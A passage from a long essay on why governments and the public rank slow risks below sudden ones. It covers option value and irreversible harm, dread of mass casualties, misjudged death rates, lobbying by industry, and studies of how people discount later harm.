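It can be sensible to delay a decision about even a serious danger. For example, a chemical might have an even chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, it will do £100 million of damage, which the government can prevent by installing £40 million of filters that have no other use. Doing nothing costs £50 million on average, so the filters seem worth buying now.

But suppose a trial will establish within a year whether the chemical is harmful, and no damage can occur before then. If the government waits, it will pay the £40 million only if the chemical turns out to be harmful, which comes to £20 million on average. The £20 million it saves on average is option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. An official facing a storm tomorrow can't wait a year to learn more about it. So there is a good case for dealing with the storm today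 and the chemical next year, even if the official believes the chemical is the greater danger. This affects the order in which officials should act, but not how serious they should consider each risk.

The calculation changes if some of the damage, worth an amount D, becomes unavoidable during the year of waiting. This damage occurs only if the chemical is harmful, so it adds half of D to the average cost of waiting, bringing it to £20 million plus D/2. Waiting is then cheaper on average than installing the filters at once only if D is below £40 million. If the trial has only a one in four chance of giving an answer, the limit falls to £10 million.

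Both problems are common with slow risks, because harm that can no longer be prevented builds up long before the evidence appears. Unless researchers have an early indicator, a government that waits loses a chance to prevent harm and learns very little.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why the usual case for delaying action against a risk can reverse when the damage is irreversible. They considered whether to preserve a natural area or develop it permanently. Suppose a dam would be worth £100 million, and the untouched valley will prove to be worth either £160 million or £20 million, with equal probability. The valley is worth £90 million on average, so a simple comparison favours the dam. But if the government waits until it knows the valley's value, it can keep the valley if it is worth £160 million and build the dam if it is worth £20 million, for an average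 of £130 million. Building at once is therefore right only if waiting would cost more than £30 million on average.

Arrow and Fisher show that even for a government that isn't especially cautious about risk, a step nobody can reverse has an extra drawback, because it prevents people from using what they learn later. With pollution, the irreversible step is often to carry on as before. A government that postpones cuts in carbon dioxide while it studies the climate keeps adding a gas that will stay in the atmosphere for centuries.

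Cutting emissions can also have irreversible costs, such as the cost of closing a power station early. Whether these costs matter more than the irreversible damage from emissions depends on how much lasting damage another year of emissions would cause and how much money the government might waste by acting now. Delay can also make later cuts much steeper, as the earlier example of a fixed carbon budget showed.

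The collapse of cod off Newfoundland shows how waiting can go wrong. During the 1980s, fisheries managers overestimated the stock and allowed catches that were too high. By the time the Canadian government closed the fishery in 1992, the stock had fallen to around 1% of its earlier size. The government did not end the moratorium until 2024. If managers had cut catches too early, they could have raised them again within a few years, but they could not easily repair the damage from cutting them too late.

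Freeman and Groom recommend that officials handle extinction and other irreversible losses by valuing options in this way, rather than by changing the discount rate. A lower rate would also raise the weight of delayed harms that people could easily undo, and it would barely affect an irreversible loss next year.

### Many deaths at once

Many people fear a disaster that kills 100 people in a day more than a disease that kills 10 people a year for ten years. Psychologists often call this a bias because the number of deaths is the same. Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, argued that it is not a bias, because sudden deaths reduce a population more over time. The population is without the victims for longer, and also without the children they would have had.

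Bodemer and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary population of 40 people, ten in each of four age groups. At each step, everyone moves up a group, the oldest group dies, and each young adult has one child. If a disaster kills five young adults at once, the population drops to 35, then to 30, where it stays. If a disease kills one young adult at each of five steps, the population also ends at 30, but reaches it at the sixth step instead of the second. Adding up the people alive at each step, they find that the population loses 20 more "people-years" to the disaster than to the disease.

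They then ran three sets of simulations. One used a group of 160 people, about the size of many early human communities. Either a disaster killed half of one age group at once, or a continuous hazard killed the same number over ten years. The disaster usually caused a greater loss of people-years over the following century, especially when the victims were children or young adults. When the victims were old, the difference was small and sometimes reversed. In another set, which used the American population of 2010, a fifth of an age group died, and the disaster caused the greater loss at every age.

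The last set used a model from ecology that did not include age. A disaster that killed 30% of a population of 100 resulted in the loss of 906 more people-years than the continuous hazard if the population was growing, 355 more if it was stable and 137 more if it was shrinking.

These comparisons do not separate the effect of deaths happening early from the effect of deaths happening together. The problem is easiest to see in the population of 40, where the disaster kills all its victims at the first step and the disease kills most of its victims later. If the disaster struck at the third step, halfway through the disease, the two totals would be equal. The 20 people-years therefore measure how early the deaths occur, not whether they occur together. The larger simulations also start both hazards at the same time and spread the continuous one over the following ten years. Their results are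 a reason to care more about earlier deaths, but a much weaker reason to care more about simultaneous ones.

Bodemer and colleagues also argue that pandemics, terrorist attacks and nuclear accidents are more likely than most continuous risks to kill young people. That may be a good reason to fear them more, but an official can account for it by counting the years of life lost, without giving extra weight to suddenness. Some of the risks that Bodemer and colleagues call continuous also don't involve a long delay, such as car accidents, in which the victims often die within minutes.

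McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’*, agree that some ways of dying may have mattered more than others in evolution, but they reject the use of people-years because the result depends on how long one counts. In the population of 40, after five steps, 45 people-years have been lost to the disaster and 25 to the disease, which makes the disaster look nearly twice as bad. After a hundred steps the totals are 995 and 975, and the hazards look almost the same. They also object that the measure leaves out how genes spread. Natural selection depends on how many copies of a gene survive, so they follow only the people who carry a particular gene.

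The model has two kinds of mortality. Some carriers die independently of one another, for example from bad luck in finding food. Others die in catastrophes, such as storms, that each kill a proportion p of all carriers at once. The number of carriers grows steadily between catastrophes, and each catastrophe multiplies it by (1 − p). Because growth is multiplicative, a large loss does disproportionate damage. A group that loses half its members has to double to recover.

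The long-run growth rate therefore depends on the average logarithm of these changes. If catastrophes happen λ times a year, they reduce it by −λ ln(1 − p), whereas the average yearly death rate from them is only λp. Dividing one by the other gives the inflation factor:

α = −ln(1 − p) / p

Evolution would favor treating a risk of dying in a catastrophe as more serious than an equal risk of dying alone, but only slightly more serious if the catastrophe is small.

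| Share of the gene's carriers killed | Inflation factor |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.005 |
| 10% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 1.19 |
| 60% | 1.53 |
| 90% | 2.56 |

A storm that killed 60% of a small band of relatives could have favoured genes for a strong fear of storms. The effect would have been weaker if people often moved between bands, because a storm that destroyed one band would then have killed a smaller share of the people carrying those genes. Modern hunter-gatherers often do move between bands, although McNamara and colleagues note that bad weather could have struck several bands at once.

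For almost all modern disasters, the factor is negligible. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, about one American in 100,000, which gives a factor of about 1.000005 for the whole country. Yet many Americans avoided flying for a year and drove instead, although driving is much more dangerous. McNamara and colleagues cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's estimate that this caused 1,595 additional road deaths. They accept that preferring to drive is not rational today, and that avoiding planes would make evolutionary sense only for someone who travelled with a large share of their close relatives.

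A government could draw two lessons from those road deaths. First, a terrorist attack does more harm than the number of direct victims suggests, about 50% more in this case, so preventing attacks is worth more. Second, fear itself can kill, and telling people how the risks compare, as Gigerenzer recommended, may be a cheap way to save lives.

Even if McNamara and colleagues are right about where dread comes from, that does not mean a government should act on it. Natural selection favours traits that spread genes, which is not a government's goal. People probably evolved a taste for sugar because it helped their ancestors survive, but doctors still advise them to eat less of it. Bodemer and colleagues come closer to recommending a policy when they suggest that governments respond to a disaster by encouraging births or immigration. That follows if the aim is to restore the size of the population,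 but this is not what worries most people who fear an earthquake.

There are better reasons to give extra weight to some sudden disasters. When a pandemic fills the hospitals, patients die whom doctors would normally have saved. A town that loses most of its nurses and engineers in one day may struggle to care for the survivors, but it could replace those workers if the losses were spread over ten years. Analysts can count these extra deaths in the expected harm without adding a separate multiplier for dread. At the extreme, a catastrophe that killed everyone would make recovery impossible.

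Freeman and Groom add an economic reason. Protection against pandemics or the largest terrorist attacks is most useful when people have less, so each pound of benefit is worth more. They recommend discounting such benefits at 1.5% instead of 3%. The lower rate raises the weight of a benefit next year by about 1.5% and that of a benefit in 20 years by 34%, so it favours protection against distant disasters much more than imminent ones. Climate economists use the same reasoning to justify cutting emissions, so the argument isn't limited to sudden risks.

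## The case that something other than delay drives the ranking

A hazard that takes decades to kill usually differs from a sudden one in other ways. Lung cancer from smoking kills people one at a time, long after they chose to start, and nobody set out to kill them, whereas a bomb kills strangers together and somebody planted it. People who care more about the bomb may be reacting to any of these differences, and timing may play no part. Statisticians call this problem confounding. When two properties tend to occur together, an observer can easily credit one with the effects of the other. Confounding affects Olson's comparison of influenza with terrorism and most other comparisons of real hazards.

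Writers often describe slow risks as familiar, spread thinly over many people, partly voluntary and hard to blame on anyone. Smoking fits most of this description, but air pollution fits it less well because few people can choose the air they breathe. If these properties explain why some slow risks rank low, slow risks without them should rank high and sudden risks with them should rank low.

### Judging how many people a hazard kills

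The simplest explanation for a low rank is that people underestimate the number of deaths. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) tested how well Americans could judge the frequency of 41 causes of death. In one experiment, about 40 people were told that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked to estimate the deaths from each of the other causes. Their estimates rose with the true numbers, but much too slowly. The typical estimate for tornadoes was 688 deaths, when the true number was 90, and for heart disease it was 25,900, when the true number was 738,000.

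The biggest killers on the list were mostly slow diseases, so a general habit of underestimating large numbers would make slow risks look neglected even if timing had no effect. Comparing causes that are about equally common is fairer, and the researchers did this by fitting a curve through all the estimates. In the last column below, a figure above 1 means people's estimate was higher than usual for a cause that common.

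| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Typical estimate | Estimate relative to the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 1.82 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 0.32 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.65 |
| Accidental falls | 17,425 | 2,585 | 0.68 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.10 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.34 |
| Lung cancer | 75,850 | 9,723 | 1.00 |
| All cancer | 328,000 | 47,523 | 1.70 |
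| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.49 |

Drama seems to explain better than speed which causes of death people overestimate or underestimate. Lichtenstein and colleagues described the underestimated causes as "undramatic, quiet killers", which fits diabetes and heart disease. But people also underestimated lightning, which kills instantly, and overestimated cancer, which is slow. How often the local newspaper reported each kind of death predicted these deviations better than any other characteristic the researchers measured.

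Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, argue that much of the overall flattening could be regression to the mean, which appears whenever estimates contain random error, rather than a bias. They asked 45 people in Germany to estimate deaths from a similar list of causes. When they grouped the causes by actual deaths, people seemed to overestimate the rare ones and underestimate the common ones. When they grouped the same data by people's estimates, the pattern reversed, and the causes with the highest estimates were less common than people thought. Random error produces both patterns, so the first one alone can't show that people underestimate common causes of death. They accept that random error doesn't explain everything, because the two patterns weren't exact mirror images.

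This objection makes the low estimate for heart disease much less significant, but it doesn't do the same to the last column in the table. Lichtenstein's team gave a second group a different starting figure, 1,000 deaths from electrocution, and that group's estimates departed from their own curve in nearly the same way (a correlation of 0.91). Random errors would not agree so closely. People do misjudge particular causes of death, but their mistakes don't match the division between slow and sudden causes.

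### Dread and the unknown

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and several colleagues began asking people to rate hazards on scales such as how new, how controllable and how deadly each seemed. Many of the ratings were correlated, and two factors, dread and unknown risk, could summarise them. Dread is high when a hazard seems catastrophic, fatal and beyond control. Unknown risk is high when a hazard seems new and poorly understood and its effects are delayed.

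Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the original 1978 study with 75 Americans and the same 30 activities and technologies. On a scale from −1 to 1, delay's association with the unknown risk factor was 0.83, and its association with the dread factor was −0.18. Participants also rated delayed hazards as newer and less likely to be fatal, so the usual description of slow risks as familiar is wrong for this list. They didn't see the delayed hazards as more voluntary.

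In the published averages, risk ratings ranged from 17 to 77 and were about 6 points lower for each step towards "delayed" on a seven-point scale. Much of this gap may be correct, because the most delayed items included X-rays, food colouring and vaccinations, which kill few people. Smoking was about as delayed as these and tied for the third-highest rating, behind handguns and nuclear power.

When Fox-Glassman and Weber took the other eight traits into account, they no longer found a clear effect of delay. Their estimate was a *rise* of about 1.4 points per step, too small to distinguish from zero. This is only weak evidence that something else drives the ranking, because just 33 of the participants rated risk, the list had only 30 hazards, and the traits overlapped so much that the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

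### What people want the government to spend money on

People may know which hazards kill the most and still want the government to spend more on others. In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman investigated this with an online survey of 3,000 Americans. His list of 100 risks included all 69 that had killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015, as well as possible catastrophes such as nuclear war. Each person saw 60 randomly chosen pairs of risks and picked one from each pair.

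The question changed every 15 pairs. For example, people chose the risk that had killed more Americans last year, the one that was more unfair to the people it harmed, or the one that the federal government had more responsibility to reduce. The most important question was which risk the government should spend more money on. A risk's score on each question was the share of its comparisons in which people chose it.

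The correlation between perceived and actual mortality was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. People picked the deadlier risk 72% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They ranked smoking, cancer and heart disease as the three deadliest risks. All three are slow, and they were also the top three in the official statistics, though in a different order.

A correlation of 0.82 is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds. Lichtenstein and colleagues found correlations of about 0.9 and warned that these did not indicate much accuracy, because the true numbers varied so widely that even crude knowledge would produce high correlations. Friedman's respondents also made some large mistakes. They ranked air pollution 63rd for deaths when it was 6th, but they ranked obesity 11th when it was 35th, so they did not underestimate every slow risk.

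Friedman then used regression to estimate how much each score mattered with the others held constant. Unfairness to victims predicted spending priority most strongly, with a coefficient of 0.41. A risk judged more unfair in 10 percentage points more of its comparisons would be expected to win about 4 points more of its spending comparisons. The coefficient was 0.34 for government responsibility but only 0.11 for harm over the past year, and chance could plausibly explain the harm figure. Worry, which is central to Weber's account of why people neglect slow risks, had no clear effect.

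People also gave higher priority to risks they expected to get worse (0.18). Someone who ignored the future would have no reason to do this.

The ranks below come from the supplement to *Priorities for Preventive Action*. Depending on the measure, rank 1 means the most deaths, the most unfairness, the most government responsibility, the greatest likelihood of getting worse or the highest spending priority.

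| Risk | Perceived deaths | Unfairness | Government responsibility | Expected worsening | Spending priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 2 | 3 | 32 | 14 | 1 |
| Terrorism | 51 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Air pollution | 63 | 21 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Climate change | 89 | 78 | 28 | 11 | 38 |
| Smoking | 1 | 72 | 35 | 58 | 45 |
| Car accidents | 5 | 25 | 40 | 34 | 48 |
| Second-hand smoke | 25 | 13 | 34 | 53 | 66 |
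| Earthquakes | 80 | 47 | 81 | 54 | 83 |
| Tornadoes | 53 | 41 | 97 | 56 | 84 |

Cancer and air pollution rank near the top, although much of their harm comes late. Earthquakes and tornadoes are sudden but rank near the bottom. Accidental falls rank 94th and bicycle accidents 96th. We should expect roughly this ranking if people care about innocent victims and government duties rather than how soon the harm comes.

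Second-hand smoke is an exception. It has much the same delay as smoking, and respondents thought it far more unfair, yet they gave it a lower priority than smoking. Friedman's coefficients predict a higher one.

Political disagreement also affects the ranking. Democrats ranked climate change 6th for spending and Republicans ranked it 69th. Both groups face the same delay before the worst damage, so delay alone can't explain the gap. Delay could still explain why both groups rank climate change lower than they otherwise would.

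A more serious limitation is that none of the survey questions covered delay. Terrorism ranked first for expected worsening, so that score clearly doesn't measure how far away a harm is. The questions about harm and deaths covered only the previous year, and the official figures, in which climate change tied for last, also counted deaths that had already happened. People could know exactly how many Americans each risk killed last year and still badly underestimate how many it will kill in 2050.

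The results are also correlations. Someone who already wants money spent on fighting terrorism may justify this by calling it the government's responsibility. The two judgments aren't identical, though, since respondents ranked nuclear war first for responsibility and 21st for spending. People also gave up nothing by stating their preferences. They ranked warfare only 24th, while the American government spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on defence, so public priorities are at best a rough guide to budgets.

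### Who pays for prevention

A government may neglect a risk that worries its voters if the people who would pay to reduce it have more influence than the people who would benefit. Political scientists have usually explained weak climate policy differently, as a collective action problem. Every country benefits when others cut emissions, so each is tempted to free ride, leaving the cost to the rest.

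In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) reviewed statistics, archives and interviews with political elites. They found surprisingly weak evidence for the influential theory that countries hold back on climate policy because they fear others will free-ride. Governments have often adopted climate policies without waiting for other countries. Aklin and Mildenberger argue that the main conflict is over who gains and who loses, and that much of it takes place within countries. A coal company knows what a carbon tax would cost it and can hire lobbyists, whereas the people who would benefit are numerous and would each gain only a little.

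Industry opposition and free riding are hard to tell apart from the outside, because a government that fears its coal industry and one that is waiting for China to act may both do nothing. Free riding probably still has some influence, since surveys have found that voters prefer climate agreements in which many countries take part. But neither explanation requires anyone to undervalue later harm. People who would have to pay also resist action on sudden risks, as landlords do when asked to strengthen buildings against earthquakes.

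Ozone depletion, leaded petrol and tobacco all do much of their harm late, but governments have responded to them very differently. Ultraviolet light that gets through a thinner ozone layer can cause skin cancer decades later, yet 13 years after the first scientific warning, governments agreed to control the chemicals that deplete ozone. They took about half a century to start phasing out leaded petrol, and tobacco is still on sale.

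One important difference was how much the producers stood to lose. DuPont was the largest manufacturer of the refrigerants and spray-can gases that damaged the ozone layer, but they were a small part of its business and it could hope to sell the substitutes. It fought early restrictions but began to support international limits in 1986, a year before the treaty. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that refused to join, which discouraged them from leaving the cuts to others. Cigarette companies had no safe cigarette to sell instead, and spent decades disputing the evidence. They could also say that smokers had chosen the risk, an argument that did not apply to people living under a damaged ozone layer.

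Leaded petrol became easier to remove when carmakers' interests changed. In the 1970s American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters to meet new limits on exhaust fumes. Lead ruins these devices, so the new cars needed unleaded fuel. The harm to children's brains was as delayed as before, but a powerful industry now had a reason to support removing lead.

The early history of leaded petrol is better evidence that timing matters, because the same product caused both sudden and slow harm. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the lead additive at a New Jersey plant, some of them in violent delirium. New York City and several other places quickly banned leaded petrol, and the manufacturer suspended sales the next year. A government committee spent about seven months studying drivers and garage workers. It found no good reason for a ban but warned that slower damage might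 appear after longer use. Sales resumed in 1926, and the slow harm to the public continued for decades.

The substance and the companies were the same in both cases, so differences between industries can't explain why the sudden deaths got a faster response. But timing wasn't the only difference. The workers had received much larger doses, and investigators could trace their deaths to one building. Their deaths were also much cheaper to prevent, since the companies could protect workers with better equipment and keep selling the product, while protecting the public from small doses meant giving up the product.

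### Delay may be the reason the victims are hard to see

Someone who blames delay can accept most of this evidence, because delay may be what hides the victims. If a factory releases a gas that kills people within an hour, people know who died and who was responsible. If the deaths come 30 years later, the factory may have closed, the victims may have moved away, and a doctor may be unable to say which exposure caused a particular cancer. People might then see less unfairness and less need for the government to act. In that case, hidden victims would be a mediator, a step by which delay lowers the ranking, rather than a confounder that happens to accompany delay.

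In Fox-Glassman and Weber's study, participants thought that people exposed to delayed hazards knew less about the danger, and they gave lower risk ratings to hazards that exposed people didn't understand. Multiplying these two relationships gives a drop in the risk rating of about 10 points for each step towards delay. Delayed hazards also seemed newer, which raised their ratings by about 6 points, and the effects of the other traits nearly cancelled out. If delay keeps people ignorant, an analysis that holds knowledge constant removes the main way delay lowers the ranking, but the analysis is right to hold it constant if people are ignorant for some other reason, such as food colouring being a technical subject.

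Hertwig and colleagues found a plausible way for delay to cause ignorance. People's judgments of the frequency of a cause of death fitted well with the number of cases they could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances. This is a sensible method for most hazards. For the mixed list of causes, the number of recalled cases correlated at 0.87 with the true number of deaths, compared with 0.43 for the number of press mentions. But when exposure to a hazard is growing and its victims won't fall ill for another 20 years, there are few cases to recall.

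The same problem might explain part of climate change's position in Friedman's survey. Respondents rated climate change as much less unfair to its victims than air pollution. If the coefficient of 0.41 is causal, rating the two as equally unfair would have moved climate change from 38th to about 16th for spending. Perhaps respondents rated it as less unfair because most of its victims are in the future. They may instead have thought it was everybody's fault, or doubted that it was harming anyone.

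A survey experiment could separate these explanations by varying delay and the visibility of victims independently. Researchers could tell people that a chemical leak will kill 100 residents of a town unless the government pays to stop it this month. Half would read that the deaths will come within weeks, and half that they will come in 20 years. Within each half, some would also read that tests can identify every victim and that one company is to blame.

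Everyone would then divide a budget between the leak and a standard comparison hazard. Every version would need the same certainty of death, cost of prevention and age at death. Otherwise people might reasonably spend less on preventing the later deaths because those deaths seem less certain, or because the victims lose fewer years of life. The researchers should also ask what discount rate each person accepts and count only the part of the gap that this rate doesn't explain.

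| Excess gap when people read nothing more | Excess gap when they know the victims and culprit | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Delay lowers the ranking even when victims and culprits are visible |
| Yes | No | Delay lowers the ranking by hiding victims and culprits |
| No | No | Delay isn't the cause, so other differences between real hazards are |

The first two results would call for different remedies. If delay lowers a risk's ranking by hiding the victims, a government could correct the ranking by identifying the people at risk and the companies responsible. If the gap remains even when people know all this, better information about victims won't be enough. We would learn little about lobbying from either result, because an experiment that lasts an afternoon can't reproduce the decades a company has to dispute the evidence of a slow harm.

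## Do people discount later harm more than they would endorse?

Impatience isn't a mistake if people accept the discount rate behind it. To show that people discount later harm more than they would endorse, researchers need to find choices that contradict each other or that people would reverse if they understood them better.

### Preference reversals

Under exponential discounting, every extra year of delay takes the same percentage off the weight of a harm. People's choices often fit a hyperbolic formula better:

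V = A / (1 + kt)

Here A is the size of an outcome, t is the delay in years, V is the weight the person gives the outcome today, and k measures how steeply they discount. If k is 0.2, the first year of delay lowers V by 17% and the twentieth lowers it by only 4%.

Someone who discounts like this can change their mind just because time has passed. Suppose a town council can build a flood barrier in year 10 at a cost of 60, and the barrier will prevent 100 of flood damage in year 15. If the councillors all have a k of 0.2, they will weigh the cost and the prevented damage as follows.

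| When they decide | Weight of the cost | Weight of the damage | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 / 3 = 20 | 100 / 4 = 25 | Build |
| Year 10 | 60 | 100 / 2 = 50 | Don't build |

The councillors plan to build the barrier, but two and a half years before they have to pay for it, they start to prefer to accept the flood, even though they have learned nothing new about either.

At a steady discount rate of 5% a year, the council would want the barrier whenever it voted, and at a steady 15% it would never want it. We might find 15% callous, but our disagreement with the councillors would be about values. The hyperbolic council is much easier to fault, because no single set of values supports both of its decisions and it could have predicted that it would abandon its own plan. But the reversal doesn't establish which decision was the mistake. Most people would trust the earlier one, but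 a councillor could reply that the cost only looked small because it was ten years away.

Economists often use a simpler model called beta-delta. Anything that happens now has a weight of 1, and anything t years away has a weight of βδ^t. Delta is an ordinary yearly discount factor, such as 0.97 (it is not the δ of the Ramsey rule). Beta is a further penalty, called present bias, that applies equally to everything that isn't immediate. With a β of 0.6 and a δ of 0.97, the council again plans to build the barrier and then refuses, since in year 10 the damage counts as only 52. But now the reversal happens only when the bill arrives. If the councillors could commit a year in advance, the barrier would be built, whereas the hyperbolic council would have to commit at least two and a half years ahead.

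### Money is a poor guide to harm

Most experiments on discounting offer people money. Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, gave hypothetical choices to 13,629 people in 61 countries. Americans, for example, chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. People discounted later money in every country, and 54% of participants showed at least one of the inconsistent patterns the researchers looked for.

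One of these patterns was present bias, in which someone prefers $500 now to $550 in a year, but prefers $550 in two years to $500 in one. If their tastes stay the same, they will reverse the second choice after a year. A more common pattern, found in 40% of participants, was to be impatient for gains but willing to take losses early. These people would rather receive $500 now than $550 in a year, and would also rather pay $500 now than $550 in a year.

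Steep discounting of money can also be sensible. Ruggeri and colleagues found extreme discounting of gains, though not of payments, in countries with very high inflation, where $550 next year may buy much less than $500 today. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues explain in *Measuring Time Preferences* that choices between earlier and later money partly reflect things other than time preference. We should therefore be careful about applying these results to floods and cancers, which are losses and, unlike money, can't be saved or invested.

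### Fines, bad air and illness

Hardisty and Weber (2009), in *Discounting Future Green*, compared how people discount future gains and losses. In their first study, 65 American adults imagined winning $250 or paying a $250 parking fine, and said what amount a year later would be equivalent. They also answered questions about a few weeks of better or worse air. A second study, of 118 people from the American ZIP codes with the worst air, added questions about health. The health rows below come from the second study, and the other rows come from the first.

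| Outcome | Now | Equivalent in a year | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning money | $250 | $337.50 | 0.35 |
| Paying a fine | $250 | $265 | 0.06 |
| Better air | 21 days | 31 days | 0.45 |
| Worse air | 21 days | 23 days | 0.08 |
| Better health | 12 weeks | 21.2 weeks | 0.77 |
| Worse health | 12 weeks | 11.9 weeks | −0.01 |

People discounted every kind of gain steeply and every kind of loss much less. They discounted a fine at roughly the rate an investor would use, and on average they didn't discount illness at all. If we looked only at the gains, we would conclude that people care very little about next year's health.

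The averages for losses are low partly because many people would rather get a loss over with. In the two studies, between 25% and 43% of participants, depending on the kind of loss, either didn't mind when it came or preferred to have it sooner. For each kind of gain, no more than 10% either didn't mind when it came or preferred to have it later. Hardisty and Weber suggest, following the economist George Loewenstein, that people dislike waiting for something unpleasant.

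This dread can outweigh discounting. Suppose someone who discounts at 3% a year will lose 100 next year, and the worry of waiting is as bad as losing another 5 today. The delayed loss is then as bad as losing about 102 today, so they would rather lose 100 now. They have a strong reason to prevent a delayed harm, since prevention also removes the worry.

Dread of waiting should therefore make people give slow risks a higher priority, but only if they know the harm is coming and expect to suffer it themselves. A worker who learns that they inhaled asbestos may worry for decades, while their employer, or a minister reading about cancers that strangers will develop in 2060, may not. The participants in these studies were also choosing when to suffer a certain loss, whereas a risk may never cause any harm. It is much more tempting to hope for the best about a possible illness than about a fine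 that must be paid.

### Do people treat the environment differently?

Researchers disagree about whether people discount environmental harm less than other harm. Gattig and Hendrickx (2007), in their review *Judgmental Discounting and Environmental Risk Perception*, concluded that they do, and noted that 30–50% of participants didn't discount environmental risks at all. Böhm and Pfister (2005), in *Consequences, morality, and time in environmental risk evaluation*, also found only weak signs of discounting. They suggested that delay has less effect on how people judge environmental risks because people see these risks as a moral matter.

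Hardisty and Weber found no significant difference between how people discount money and how they discount environmental outcomes. They point out that the studies in Gattig and Hendrickx's review did not compare the two directly, and that earlier researchers had tended to compare environmental losses with financial gains. When Hardisty and Weber compared losses of both kinds in their first study, 28% of participants declined to discount a fine and 35% declined to discount worse air. On this view, the earlier results mostly reflected the known tendency to discount losses less than gains.

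This is a convincing criticism of the older comparisons, but it doesn't refute the moral explanation. To make the air scenarios match the fine, Hardisty and Weber described a temporary change lasting a few weeks and told participants to consider only their personal preference. That removes most of what might make pollution a moral issue, such as harm to other people or future generations. They accept that their results probably don't reflect how people discount real environmental outcomes. Their first study was also too small to detect anything but a large difference.

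Later research has produced mixed results, but little sign that people are especially careless about later environmental harm. *Time preferences and risk aversion*, an experiment comparing environmental and financial choices, supports using the same discount rates for both, although people were more reluctant to gamble with environmental outcomes. Gong, Krantz and Weber, in *Why Chinese Discount Future Financial and Environmental Gains but not Losses More*, found that people discounted the benefits of using the environment more than money, but discounted the value of its mere existence about as much as money.

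### Lives now or lives later

In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Cropper, Aydede and Portney asked a question much closer to the ranking of slow and sudden risks. In telephone surveys of about 3,000 American households, people chose between two pollution programmes with the same cost. For example, one would save 100 lives now and the other would save 200 lives in 25 years. A follow-up question changed the numbers or the dates, so the researchers could estimate how many later lives the median respondent thought equivalent to one life today.

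The last two columns show the number of later lives that would equal one life today at steady rates of 3% and 7%.

| Delay | Lives equal to one today | Implied yearly rate | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 17% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 years | 3 | 11% | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 25 years | 6 | 7% | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| 50 years | 11 | 5% | 4.4 | 29 |
| 100 years | 44 | 4% | 19 | 868 |

Over five years, the median respondent discounted later lives far more steeply than any official rate would justify. Over a century, the median respondent gave later lives about 20 times as much weight as a regulator using a steady 7% rate would, but less than half as much as one using 3%. Compared with official practice, the public therefore appears to neglect later lives most over the next decade, and the gap shrinks or even reverses for the distant future.

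The falling rate also implies a preference reversal. Today, one life in 50 years counts the same as four lives in 100 years, because 44 divided by 11 is 4. But if people in 50 years answer as these respondents did, they will demand that 11 lives be saved 50 years later for each life they give up. A programme that saves six lives in 100 years for each life lost in 50 years would therefore be approved now but rejected in 50 years. However, Cropper and colleagues asked different people about most of these delays, so the table doesn't show that any one person is inconsistent.

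The extreme answers are hard to interpret as discounting. When asked to choose between saving 100 people today and 7,000 people in a century, 47% of respondents chose the 100. About 10% preferred saving fewer people later to saving more now, some of them because they felt responsible for future generations. Many of those who always chose the present said that better technology would make it easier to save people in the future, or that the future was uncertain. They may have cared just as much about later lives but doubted that the later programme would be needed or would work.

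In *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, Shane Frederick (2003) gave 401 people several versions of a question comparing present and future generations. The amount they discounted varied widely depending on whether the wording made them think about considerations such as uncertainty. They discounted less when they filled in an equivalent number themselves than when they chose between two programmes. In many versions, they showed no preference for the present generation.

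If people's answers depend this much on how the question is worded, they may have no settled discount rate for their choices to violate. Their apparent neglect of later deaths may come from the questionnaire, which weakens the claim that the public neglects those deaths. It equally weakens the case of an official who wants to justify a high discount rate by pointing to public opinion.

Uncertainty is probably a large part of why people discount later harm. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, asked people to choose between certainly saving one person today and possibly saving ten people in a future generation. They varied the chance of success from 0% to 100%, and the date from 100 to 100,000 years ahead. Someone who cared only about the expected number of lives saved would choose the ten whenever the chance was above 10%, whatever the date.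 In the first study, the 246 participants were more willing to save the future people as the chance of success rose, but they required a higher chance for more distant generations.

Taken literally, this means people discount distance in time as well as uncertainty. But participants may have assumed a lower chance than the one stated, because it is hard to believe that anything we do today is certain to save exactly ten people in 100,000 years. Further experiments by Law and colleagues suggest that seeing a benefit as more certain makes people care more about future generations, rather than the other way round. If so, some apparent discounting is a judgement about probability, which evidence could correct.

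### Hyperbolic discounting without any delay

Perhaps people look inconsistent because discounting requires difficult arithmetic. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this by removing the delay and keeping the arithmetic. In an ordinary problem, a participant might value $50 received in 12 months. In its "atemporal mirror", they value $50 that the experimenters will shrink by 4% 12 times and pay immediately. The mirror has a correct answer, which is $30.64, or $7.05 if the money shrinks 48 times.

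Nobody has to wait in the mirrors, so impatience and temptation can't affect the answers. Yet participants undervalued payments after a few steps and overvalued them after many, which is the hyperbolic pattern. Fitting the beta-delta model to these answers gives a β of 0.85, which economists would normally call strong evidence of present bias. People who made larger errors in the mirrors also tended to be more hyperbolic in the real delay problems, with a correlation of 0.34.

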